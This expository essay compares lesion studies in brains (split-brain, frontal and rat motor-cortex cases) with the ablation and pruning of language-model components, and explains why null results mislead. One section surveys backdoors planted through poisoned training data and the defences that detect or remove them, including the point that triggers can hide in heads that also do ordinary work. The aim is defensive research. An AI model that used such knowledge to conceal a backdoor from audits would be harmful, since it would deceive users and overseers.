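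How patients responded mattered as much as which pictures they saw. Sperry (1981), in *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, recalls that the disconnected right hemisphere could read printed words and follow spoken descriptions when the patient answered by pointing or picking out an object. Neurologists had long thought that the right hemisphere could not understand words, because damage to the left often abolished reading or the comprehension of speech. The finding contradicted this view so strongly that Joseph Bogen, one of the patients' surgeons, withdrew his name from the first papers on language. Sperry thought that a damaged left hemisphere suppresses the right one while the two are connected. Critics suggested that years of epilepsy had spread language unusually widely in these patients. On either account, a test that accepts only spoken answers cannot detect understanding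 in a hemisphere that does not speak.

### Why ordinary life hid the disconnection

According to Sperry, six months to a year after the operation, a patient with no other major brain damage would usually pass unnoticed in a first conversation, and even in a routine medical examination. Outside the laboratory, patients move their eyes, so both hemispheres soon see the same things. Patients also find ways around the missing connection. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) lists three candidates: pathways below the cortex that surgeons leave intact, control of the upper arm by the hemisphere on the same side, and "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere makes a small movement of the eyes or face that the other can detect.

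One patient, known as Joe, learned a deliberate version of cross-cueing. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left, where his speaking hemisphere could not see it. Joe guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, and in this way he arrived at the right digit. An examiner who recorded only the final answer would have found nothing wrong. (de Haan and colleagues note another possible reading, that Joe knew the digit all along and had trouble putting it into words.)

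A substitute route can also be good enough for an easy test but fail on a harder one. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* (Brown and Paul, 2024) reviews studies of people born without a corpus callosum, who usually keep a smaller bridge, the anterior commissure. When shown one letter on each side, these people could judge normally whether the two matched. With patterns of six dots, which contain more information, their performance fell to chance. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, they scored in line with their general IQ on the standard version but significantly below it on the advanced one. A study that used only the letters and the standard matrices would have found no impairment from lacking a callosum.

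### Four patients in 2025

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a good test can establish with only four patients, and what its limits are. All four had undergone surgery for epilepsy. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, they had left about one centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part, which anatomists associate mainly with vision.

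Most tasks had an uncrossed version, in which the same hemisphere received the information and produced the response, and a crossed version, in which one hemisphere received the information and the other had to respond. For example, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then indicated the same place either on that hand (uncrossed) or on the other hand (crossed). Someone who fails only the crossed version has understood the instructions and can feel the touch, so the problem is probably in transferring information between the hemispheres. The table gives correct answers out of attempts, with uncrossed trials first.

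| Task | BT (splenium left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen to one side | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | not tested |
| Locating a touch | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming an object held in one hand | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | 8/8, 8/8 | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | not tested |
| Making a gesture on spoken command | 6/6, 6/6 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

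All three patients with a complete cut showed a disconnection, and BT showed none. The evidence is clearest for TJ, who located every touch when she answered with the same hand but only 4 of 30 when she had to use the other. With her left hand she made 4 of 12 gestures on spoken command but copied all 9 that the experimenter made, so weakness or lack of effort cannot explain her failures.

NR, however, passed the crossed versions of the block and gesture tasks despite having no callosum. His family said that he regularly did rehabilitation exercises similar to the block task, and Bekir and colleagues also suggest that both of his hemispheres may be able to handle spatial patterns and speech. If each hemisphere can do a task alone, the crossed version doesn't require information to pass between them. The two tasks were therefore poor tests of callosal function in NR, although they seem to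 have worked for TJ.

Some of the tests had too few trials to support firm conclusions. The researchers counted a score as a failure if it did not differ significantly from guessing. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which counted as a failure (p = 0.058), while BT's four of five counted as a pass (p = 0.007). TJ had only one left-hand trial on that task, because she said she felt nothing in the hand, and even a correct answer would not have reached significance. BT's perfect scores are also uncertain, since ten correct answers out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

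BT's results are still surprising, because the standard map of the callosum places the transfer of touch in fibres further forward, which he had lost. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass only the visual tasks. The lack of a touch deficit in BT is informative because the same test detected one in all three patients with a complete cut. His result shows that a small remnant, years after the operation, can support a function that researchers had assigned to the missing part. A companion brain-imaging study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, also presents its results as a challenge to the standard map.

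The missing fibres may have been active before the operation. The team first tested BT almost six years after surgery and has no earlier results for him, whereas some other patients with only the splenium left had selective deficits within six months of surgery. His brain may have reorganised around the remnant. Time alone is probably not enough, since de Haan and colleagues describe patients who still could not compare shapes across the midline many years after a complete cut. The size of the remnant may also matter, and Bekir and colleagues suggest that an earlier patient kept too little of the splenium to reorganise. Their battery included no test of whatever the front of the callosum does, and they concede that their bedside tasks may be insensitive to it.

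A network ablation can leave a remnant in the same way. If a researcher removes 31 of the 32 attention heads in a layer and the model still copies a name from earlier in the text, the remaining head may be carrying the information. The researcher can check by removing that head too. If the model then fails, that would show that the test was sensitive and that one head had been enough for the task.

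### How general the disconnection is

Researchers still disagree about how completely the operation divides the brain. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that a patient with a complete cut could respond to a picture on either side with either hand or by speaking, and argued that the control of action remains unified. De Haan and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the dispute, agree on several findings. Most patients cannot tell whether two shapes match when one appears on each side. But every patient tested so far could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. Patients can also judge whether two line segments on opposite sides line up, and whether two successive dots seem to move from one side to the other.

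Bekir and colleagues found no such unity in their three patients and suspect that cross-cueing explains Pinto's results. Their study replicates the classic pattern, but three patients are too few to show how common it is, and the study did not repeat all the tasks on which earlier patients succeeded. Results can also depend on how a patient approaches a task. *Visual integration across fixation* describes patient DDC, who was very poor at matching stimuli across the midline but was confident he was doing well. When the experimenters made him work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from the two sides.

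The evidence therefore suggests that patients without a callosum usually cannot transfer the identity of a shape or the exact place of a touch between hemispheres, but can often transfer simpler visual information. Someone who tested only whether patients could detect and locate visual stimuli would have concluded, as Akelaitis did, that the callosum makes little difference.

### Frontal patients who pass the tests

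Choosing tests is harder when the damage is to the front of the brain, because nobody has a hypothesis about its function as simple as "it carries information across". The best-known patient is EVR, an accountant who lost the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes to surgery. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox. A Scoping Review* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) summarises his case. His IQ remained above 130, and he scored well on tests of executive function, the planning and control of behaviour. Yet he could no longer do his job properly, and simple everyday tasks could take him hours.

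Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three more such patients in 1991. All had extensive frontal damage and scored above 112 on both the verbal and performance parts of a standard intelligence test, where the average is 100. Shallice and Burgess noticed that formal tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. The examiner sets the goal, explains the rules and says when to begin, and so takes over much of what the frontal lobes might otherwise do.

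They designed two tests without that help. In the Six Element Test, a person has six small tasks and must decide when to switch between them. The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a real shopping area. The person must buy certain things, find and write down information, and be at a given place on time, while following rules such as spending as little money as possible. All three patients did badly on both tests, as Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) report in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*.

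*Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (Antoniak, Clores and colleagues, 2019) describes a modern version that still requires shoppers to organise themselves. Examiners follow the shopper around a department store and record omitted tasks, partial failures and broken rules. If the shopper asks for advice, the examiners reply only "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best", because any further help could hide the deficit.

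The original errands study compared its three patients with only nine healthy people. Later versions of the test have distinguished healthy people from several other groups, including people with brain injury, multiple sclerosis and schizophrenia. This suggests that the test is sensitive, but also that a poor score doesn't identify the damaged region or the lost ability. Antoniak and colleagues say the test shows how executive problems affect behaviour and should not count as a measure of executive function itself. A broad test like this can reveal that something is wrong, but narrower tests are then needed to identify the problem.

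Chau and colleagues describe some narrower tests in their review of the frontal pole, the foremost part of the frontal lobe. Patients with damage there often do well on standard tests, although brain scans of healthy people show activity there during many complex tasks. The reviewers think this is more likely because the tests are insensitive than because other regions compensate easily for the damage. In one study, 18 patients generally performed normally on a well-structured planning puzzle but poorly when planning a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of time and money. Another patient, Z.P., often failed to respond to an occasional cue while busy with a different task, although he could repeat the instructions accurately. A test of whether he remembered the instructions would have missed his difficulty in acting on them at the right moment.

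Clinicians call this mismatch between good test scores and poor everyday functioning the "frontal lobe paradox". Newstead and colleagues question how much evidence supports it. They found 28 relevant documents among 20,537 search results. Six of the seven case studies were from before 2000, and many of the more recent publications were position papers that cited the same few patients or one another. Three of the four news articles that used the term traced to one position paper from 2018.

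Newstead and colleagues' criticism of the citations is fair, and it means that nobody can tell from this literature how many frontal patients have normal test scores despite a serious deficit. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that this can happen, because a few well-documented patients are enough to establish that. Newstead and colleagues also do not dispute that traditional tests miss some frontal deficits. Their search relied on six phrases, such as "frontal lobe paradox" and "dysexecutive syndrome", and the study of 18 patients planning a trip is not among the 28 documents.

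### Layer pruning and multiple-choice tests

Removing layers from language models has produced a similar mismatch. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted runs of consecutive layers from several models. They looked for runs that changed the direction of the residual stream as little as possible. If x is the stream entering a run of layers at the last token and x′ is the stream leaving it, their measure was

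d = (1/π) · arccos(x · x′ / (|x| |x′|))

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. They deleted the run with the smallest average d and then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the join. Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks barely fell until a large fraction of the layers had gone, up to half in some models, and then dropped sharply towards guessing. Gromov and colleagues suggested that training might be making poor use of the deeper layers, or that the shallower layers might hold most of the knowledge.

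The fine-tuning complicates the inference because it gave the remaining layers a chance to adapt. Which layers look redundant also depends on the method of comparison, as Garcia's experiments with replacement and interchange showed. The choice of benchmark mattered a great deal too. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to score the right option above three others, once. It doesn't have to write anything, keep track of intermediate results or continue from its own earlier output.

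*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared two ways of scoring models with layers removed. When the researchers looked only at the probabilities a model gave to ready-made answers, they could remove most layers with little loss, and only the first few were critical. When the model had to generate its answers, the middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for keeping long passages coherent. Knowledge and retrieval depended mostly on shallow layers, so a test made up of factual questions would miss much of what the deeper layers contribute.

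The deficit can appear after a very small removal. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning to solve hard problems. Deleting one or two layers could make performance on long reasoning problems collapse, while scores on knowledge questions and short reasoning problems stayed stable. Ordinary fine-tuning did not restore this ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that pruned models failed at arithmetic and at closing brackets in code. Fine-tuning a pruned model on answers the original model had written recovered much more of its performance on classification than on generative reasoning.

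These results refute the claim that the deleted layers do nothing, but they do not show that the layers are specialised for reasoning, because slight damage of any kind can have a large effect over a long chain of steps. Suppose a model needs 200 correct steps to solve a problem, and an ablation lowers its chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its chance of solving the problem falls from about 13% to less than 2%. A test of single steps would need thousands of trials to detect the same damage reliably.

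A researcher can separate the two possibilities by giving the ablated model a correct partial solution and asking only for the next step. If the model does slightly worse on every kind of step, the collapse probably comes from accumulated errors. If it fails mainly on one kind, for example carrying digits in addition, that is a better clue to what the missing layer did. Like the uncrossed trials in the callosum study, this comparison separates the suspected function from everything else the task requires.

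### The Junk DNA hypothesis

Magnitude pruning, a common way to compress a model, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Engineers had found that removing many of these weights had little effect on standard benchmarks. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed that the small weights matter for difficult tasks. The name refers to stretches of DNA that biologists once dismissed as useless and later found to have functions.

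Researchers pruned models to different degrees and tested them on tasks of varying difficulty. As they removed more small weights, performance fell further on harder tasks than on easier ones. Further training on the hard tasks did not fully repair the damage. Quantization, which stores every weight less precisely but removes none, did not show the same clear relation with difficulty. Testing only on easy tasks would therefore have made the small weights seem inert.

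Other experiments support the general warning but suggest that the kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found that pruned models could lose much of their ability on knowledge-intensive tasks after the removal of only 25–30% of their weights, even though perplexity had hardly changed. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that shrinking a model by more than about 30% clearly harmed its recall of facts from training. But a model shrunk by 60–70% could still largely use information in the prompt, including finding answers in a long context and learning a rule from examples.

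Difficulty alone doesn't predict which abilities will fail first, since recalling a fact is not obviously harder than learning a rule from examples. The order of failure also seems to depend on the kind of removal. In the studies above, deleting whole layers damaged long reasoning but spared knowledge, while deleting scattered weights damaged the recall of facts but spared several ways of using the prompt. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a single "hard" benchmark as proof that a set of tests is demanding enough.

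### Building a battery from hypotheses

Adding benchmarks at random is an inefficient way to look for an unknown function, and it can fail even with a wide variety of tests, as Akelaitis's work shows. It is better to choose tests based on what the component could plausibly do. Suppose that ablating an attention head in a language model has no effect on multiple-choice scores or on how well the model predicts text on average. The researcher could then proceed as follows.

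1. **Collect hypotheses from other evidence.** The callosum's anatomy suggested that it carries information between hemispheres, and activity in scans suggested that the frontal pole does something in complex tasks. For a head, the equivalent evidence is which tokens it attends to, which inputs produce its largest outputs and which later components read them. Say that this head attends from the end of a line of code to the last bracket still open. One hypothesis is that it helps the model to close brackets correctly. Another is that it tracks how deeply the code is nested.

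2. **Write a task that requires each function, and block the ways around it.** Gazzaniga's flashes were brief so that patients could not move their eyes. In the code example, indentation might reveal which bracket to close, so the test should use code without indentation. It should also vary the type of bracket, because a model that always guesses the commonest type would otherwise score well.

3. **Pair it with a control task that differs only in the suspected function.** The uncrossed trials did this for the callosum. Here, the control could be code of the same length in which the open bracket is only two tokens back, where simpler mechanisms might be enough. A deficit in both versions would suggest general damage, while a deficit only at long range would support the hypothesis.

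4. **Vary the demand.** People born without a callosum could match letters but not patterns of dots. The researcher should increase the distance and the number of open brackets until even the intact model begins to make mistakes. If the intact model scores 100% throughout, a weaker model might do so too, and if it is close to guessing, there is no ability left to lose.

5. **Change the form of the response.** The right hemisphere could point to answers that it could not speak, and Z.P. could repeat instructions that he failed to carry out. The researcher should therefore record the probability of the correct bracket and also let the model write whole programs by itself.

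6. **Show that the test can detect a loss.** BT's normal performance on touch is informative because patients with a complete cut failed the same test. If no known component affects bracket closing, the researcher can remove the whole layer, or several layers, and check that the score falls. The number of trials should be large enough to reveal the smallest deficit that would matter.

7. **Add at least one broad, loosely structured task.** All the hypotheses may be wrong, as they might have been for the frontal patients. A long programming job in which the model must set its own intermediate goals is a rough counterpart to the Multiple Errands Test. If the ablated model does worse, its errors can suggest new hypotheses for narrower tests.

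If the head passes all these tests, the researcher can report that removing it caused no detectable loss in closing brackets or tracking nesting, up to the distances and depths tested, and no visible harm on the broader task. The report should also list plausible functions that the tests didn't cover, as Bekir and colleagues did when they acknowledged that their tasks might miss what the front of the callosum does.

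## Test rare conditions and later learning

Removing a component may have no visible effect, even in a well-planned set of tests, because the situation in which it matters rarely arises or because it was needed during training but not afterward. Experiments on the motor cortex of rats have shown examples of both.

The motor cortex is the region of the brain's surface where weak electrical currents evoke movements. Damage to it can paralyse a person, but rats without it keep most of their movements, and the most consistent lasting problem researchers had found in them was clumsy grasping. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) doubted that such a large structure had evolved just to improve a rat's grip. They followed up a recording from cats, whose motor cortex became much more active when a ladder rung dropped under their weight than during ordinary steps.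 Nobody had tested whether the cats needed that activity to recover from the drop.

### A step that gives way

The team compared 11 controls with 11 rats that had lesions in the forelimb area of the motor cortex on both sides. They waited four weeks after surgery so that temporary effects could pass. Each rat then ran back and forth over eight narrow metal steps in the dark to get water. A motorised brake held each step firm or let it swing under the rat's weight. The motors ran through a random series of movements before every trial, so their noise gave no warning.

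At first all the steps were firm. After several days of training, the steps in the middle gave way without warning.

| Measure | 11 controls | 11 rats with lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossing time, last training session on firm steps | 4.64 s | 4.39 s |
| Rats that mainly halted when the steps first gave way | 1 | 8 |
| Average crossing time, sixth session with unstable steps | 4.37 s | 3.57 s |

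Control rats usually adjusted their movements at once or stopped to examine the step with their whiskers and paws. Most of the rats with lesions just halted, for up to several seconds. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). Yet both groups later learned to cross when every step was unstable. When the experimenters varied the steps at random, both groups also adjusted their posture based on what had happened on the previous two crossings.

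Average crossing times would have hidden the deficit, because a four-second halt on one of 40 crossings raises a rat's average by only a tenth of a second.

The lesions varied a lot in size, probably because the injection pipette sometimes blocked. Five averaged 22.5 cubic millimetres and six averaged 3.8. Lopes and colleagues report that the rats with the largest lesions halted, while those with the smallest reacted quickly. But eight rats halted and only five had large lesions, so at least three rats with small lesions must have halted too. The rat with the largest lesion refused to cross after its first session with unstable steps. After the experimenters made the course easier for a while, it mastered the hardest version, so it had not lost the ability to make the movements.

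Six more rats had much larger lesions, and five of them completed the tests. They crossed firm steps as fast as the controls, though they slipped almost four times as often. When the steps first gave way, two stopped and one fell onto the step. The other two walked on for several trials without appearing to notice any change.

Lopes and colleagues propose that the motor cortex in rats mainly helps the older movement systems below it cope with unexpected events. If so, tests that repeat one task in a stable setting leave out the situations the motor cortex evolved to handle. They say they have too few results to draw a final conclusion. The deficit looks real, but its explanation is less certain, because halting could reflect trouble working out what had happened as well as trouble moving. More data is hard to collect because a rat can meet its first collapse only once. But a language model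 with fixed weights carries nothing over from one text to the next, so a researcher can give it a "first" surprise thousands of times.

### Needed for learning but not afterwards

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, studied the same lever-pressing skill as Otchy and colleagues. Rats that lost their motor cortex after training could still perform the skill, but rats that lost it before training never learned to. The learning test included 11 rats with lesions and 15 without, according to lecture slides by Ölveczky (2015), whose laboratory ran the experiment.

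In a follow-up, *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) traced the effect to motor cortex neurons that send fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that the rats need for this skill. They estimate that they silenced only about half of these neurons in the treated areas, yet none of the untrained rats learned the task within 30,000 trials, and some that continued past 60,000 still failed. Control rats needed about 18,600 trials on average. Silencing the same pathway after training had no effect, but silencing the neurons that connect the thalamus to the striatum destroyed the learned skill and prevented the rats from relearning it.

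Wolff and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex guides changes in the striatum during learning, after which the striatum and thalamus can produce the movement without the motor cortex. The silenced neurons also branch to other areas, which may have contributed to the result. A study of trained rats alone would have correctly shown that they could perform the skill without this pathway, but not that they had needed it to learn the skill.

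The same movement can depend on the motor cortex in one animal and not in another. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, trained rats to make sequences of three movements. Rats that had practised only one fixed sequence could largely perform it without a motor cortex. In rats that had also learned to follow visual cues that kept changing the order, a lesion disrupted the fixed sequence as well. The kind of skill matters too. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* found that mice could not reach for a food pellet while light silenced their cortex. It also notes that one unusual rat in the study by Kawai and colleagues, which aimed precisely at the lever, got worse after its lesion.

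Some components of a deployed language model might affect the output only on rare inputs, and ablation will reveal them if the researcher finds such an input. Others might have no effect on any output of the present model but change what it can learn from further training. Ablating a model with fixed weights can't reveal those, whatever the input.

### Attention heads that are dormant on some kinds of text

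Attention heads have a way of switching themselves off. At each position in a text, a head produces a weighted average of vectors, one for each token up to that point:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aⱼ = 1

Here vⱼ is the vector for token j and aⱼ is the weight that the head gives it. The weights must add up to 1, so the head can't give every token zero weight. But it can keep its output small by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose vector is close to zero, usually the first one in the text. If that token has a weight of 0.98 and a vector of length 0.01, and the other vectors have length 1, the output has a length of at most about 0.03.

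In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on sequences in which the next token usually depended only on the current one. After any of three special tokens, however, the model had to repeat the token that came just before the special token. The head learned to do this copying and was dormant everywhere else. Zeroing it made copying worse than random guessing but did not affect the other predictions.

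They then found a similar head in the language model Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 was dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Zeroing it hardly changed how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, but made its predictions of code much worse. They report that many other heads behave similarly, though the conditions that activate them are often harder to describe.

Guo and colleagues also explain how a head becomes dormant. If the model can already predict the next token without the head, and information from other tokens would make the prediction worse, training shifts the head's attention weight onto the near-zero vector and shrinks that vector further. They proved this for a simplified model, and the same pattern appeared during the training of a real one. If this explanation is right, a head that is dormant on ordinary text may do something on other text that would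 make predictions worse on ordinary text.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found that they could zero an average of about 12% of the heads in 14 models while keeping accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark within one percentage point. They chose the heads afresh for each input, so the result shows that many heads are unnecessary for any one question, without identifying a fixed 12% that an engineer could delete.

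### Units that respond to a planted trigger

An attacker who tampers with training data can give a network a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, while leaving its behaviour on other inputs normal. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a typical defender, who can inspect the whole model and may have a small set of clean inputs, but knows neither the trigger nor the response. If the defender ablates components and tests the model on those clean inputs, the backdoor will be inactive during the test.

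*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that some neurons in a backdoored face-recognition network were inactive on clean images but active on images that contained the trigger. The paper's defence, an early one, therefore removes neurons in order of their average activity on clean images, starting with the least active. The first removals change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither kind of image. Further removals disable the backdoor while accuracy on clean images stays about the same. The defender stops when that accuracy begins to fall. In the networks tested, the attack kept working until 68% to 82% of the neurons had been removed.

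On clean images, removing a neuron that never responds gives the same null result as removing one that carries the backdoor. A defender can disable the backdoor by removing all the quiet neurons without knowing which ones carry it, but someone who intends to leave them in place and call them harmless must know whether any of them do.

There is little evidence for such dedicated neurons in language models, and most recent work concerns attention heads that look ordinary until the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some heads in models with a backdoor concentrated their attention on the trigger, but their attention looked normal on clean text. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that several heads attended to text in almost the same way when the trigger was present,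 and used this similarity to decide which heads to repair. Repairs can be incomplete, as in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), where a defence reduced average attention to the trigger only from 0.37 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.48 to 0.43 in another.

A planted response need not use idle components. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined models in which a trigger, planted during the original training, makes the model switch to another language. They listed the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in encoding the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of different heads on the two lists. Ablating one of the shared heads on ordinary text might well show that it helps to set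 the language, and an auditor might then stop looking for other functions. A search for rare functions should therefore include components that already have a known job.

### Idle units and later training

Whether a unit affects the output and whether it can learn are separate matters, as a little calculus shows. Suppose a unit receives inputs x, weights them by u, and outputs h = f(u·x), where f is a fixed function. It then adds w·h to some later quantity y. Zeroing the unit changes y by w·h. Training, meanwhile, adjusts the weights in proportion to their effect on the model's error. If δ is the rate at which the error changes with y, that effect (the gradient) is

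- δ · h for the outgoing weight w
- δ · w · f′(u·x) · x for the incoming weights u

If the outgoing weight w is 0 and the unit's output h is 3, removing the unit changes nothing. But the gradient on w is 3δ, so one training step can give the unit an influence. A unit that outputs 0 can still have a gradient on its incoming weights if w is not 0 and f has a nonzero slope there. A common choice for f is max(0, u·x), which is flat wherever u·x is negative. If u·x is negative on every training example, the gradients on the incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, and the unit stays as it is until new data or changes in earlier layers push u·x above zero.

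He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a neuron "silent" only if its output and its gradient are both zero. They trained a program to choose the picture quality of streamed video while the connection speed alternated between high and low. More and more of its neurons stopped producing any output, most never recovered, and the program adapted poorly. Resetting silent neurons improved its quality score by 178% in these deliberately harsh conditions, and by 1.6% on ordinary recordings of connection speeds. The silent neurons were of little use, but the network benefited from replacing them with neurons that could learn.

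Zero output alone is a poor reason to reset a neuron. Like He and Liu, *PRIME* (2026) notes that a quiet neuron may be receiving a strong learning signal. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that methods leaving fewer dormant neurons did not always perform better.

The closest test of what a network loses when units are deleted is in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026). Jin and Li trained small image-recognition networks on five kinds of content, then continued training on data that kept two kinds, showed a third only rarely and dropped the others. Their method removed units that the rest of the network had largely stopped using. Another version switched these units off but stored their weights, and switched them back on when they were needed for an input. With one training algorithm, storing the units preserved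 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accuracy on the rare content than removing them, and with another it preserved 1.2 to 2.2 points more. So some units that looked disposable still held useful knowledge. However, the networks had only three hidden layers, and the images were about as simple as handwritten digits.

For language models, there is very little direct evidence on this question:

- Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons that contributed little from models specialised in mathematics or programming. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 15–20% had gone, and fine-tuning restored much of it. That shows that the remaining neurons could relearn an old task, which may be easier than learning a new one.
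- *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reset parts of the attention layers in a small language model that had become slow to learn. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored learning in six runs out of six. Resetting the weights that determine what heads write to the residual stream restored it in none. But the experiment did not select parts for being idle.
- Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the overall distribution of activity across heads. The distribution could stay the same even if some heads became active and others went quiet, and they did not remove any heads before the fine-tuning.

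None of these studies repeats the experiment by Kawai and colleagues in a language model. To do so, a researcher could choose a set of heads whose joint ablation has no measurable effect, then fine-tune two copies of the model on a new task, one intact and one without those heads. A third copy, without other heads that seem idle, would show whether any impairment is specific to the first set. After training, the researcher would ablate the first set in the intact copy.

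| Removing the heads before training | Removing them after training | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Slows or prevents learning | Harms the new skill | Training recruited the heads for the skill |
| Slows or prevents learning | Has no effect | The heads helped with learning only, or a backup now covers for them |
| Has no effect | Harms the new skill | The model uses the heads when it has them, but can learn another way |
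| Has no effect | Has no effect | No sign that the heads matter for this task |

The second row is the pattern in Kawai's rats. Nobody seems to have shown whether it occurs in language models.

### How to search for activating conditions

The simplest search is to run the model on a large and varied collection of text and keep the passages where the component's output is largest. Ablating the component on those passages is a much harder test than ablating it on average text. A collection that included code would have been enough for head 25 in Llama 2. The size of the output is a better guide than the pattern of attention. In the models that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, a score based only on attention to the first token identified fewer than 5% of heads as inactive, compared with 12% for the best scores.

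A component can also matter without being unusually active. Its output may be much the same on all text and make a difference only when other clues to the answer are missing. The researcher should therefore also search for inputs on which ablation has the largest total effect, positive or negative. One way is to start from a passage, change one token at a time and keep the changes that increase the size of the effect. The resulting text is often meaningless. If ablation has a large effect on it, that refutes the claim that the component never matters, but it provides little evidence about ordinary use until someone finds natural text with a similar effect.

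Stress tests put the model in a situation its routine doesn't cover. To imitate the collapsing step, a researcher could write a long list that follows a strict rule, break the rule once, and measure the model's predictions immediately afterwards. Later violations test something different, because the model has already seen one in the same text. For a model that works as an agent, the surprise could be an error from a tool that has always worked.

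A test on a shifted distribution uses a different kind of input throughout, such as another language, an old dialect, a much longer document, or a familiar task in an unfamiliar form. *The regulation of rhythmic locomotion by motor cortical and dopaminergic inputs* gives an example in mice. With both the motor cortex and the striatum silenced, the mice kept up a steady run 94% of the time when the treadmill went forwards, but only 6% of the time when it went backwards.

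Strange inputs can make a model more sensitive to damage of any kind, so the researcher should run random controls on them too.

### What a failed search leaves open

A search for inputs that activate a component can fail because no such input exists or because the search never tried the right one. Suppose a component responds only to one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, too many to test them all. Changing one token at a time works if a partly correct sequence produces a partial response. But if the component doesn't respond until all five tokens are right, four correct tokens produce the same result as none, so the search can't tell which changes bring it closer.

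Testing enough random inputs can put an upper bound on how often an effect occurs in similar text. This bound is useful if deployment inputs come from the same source, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who can supply a rare trigger deliberately.

After a failed search, the researcher can report the largest output and the largest effect found, the kinds of input covered, and the amount of searching done. In deployment, the operator can record the component's output and flag any input that pushes it well beyond the range seen in testing. That would catch some conditions the search missed, but not a planted response that runs through heads that are also active on ordinary inputs. If someone later fine-tunes the model, the researcher has to repeat the search, because both the component and the parts that read its output may have changed.

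## Measure small and uneven effects

A study can test the right inputs and still miss what a component does, because the effect is too small to detect in the sample or occurs on too few inputs to noticeably change the average. Researchers then usually report "no significant change". This means only that chance could plausibly have produced a change as large as the one they saw, so the component may still have an effect. In a small enough sample, even a large effect can fail to reach significance.

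### How often studies miss a real effect

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real effect. Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings*, measured power using data from 360 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes. They found a region where damage was associated with difficulty repeating nonsense words such as "gart". Damage there explained about 11% of the variation in scores, after adjusting for lesion size and several other abilities. They then drew random samples of several sizes from the same patients, 6,000 of each size, and repeated the analysis on each sample.

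| Patients in the sample | Samples that showed a significant effect |
|---|---|
| 30 | 37% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 90 | 88% |
| 180 | over 99% |

With 30 patients, a researcher would have missed the relationship almost two times out of three, though more than half of the samples that missed it estimated its strength about right. The true effect may be weaker than 11%, because Lorca-Puls and colleagues chose the region using the same patients. If so, small samples would do even worse.

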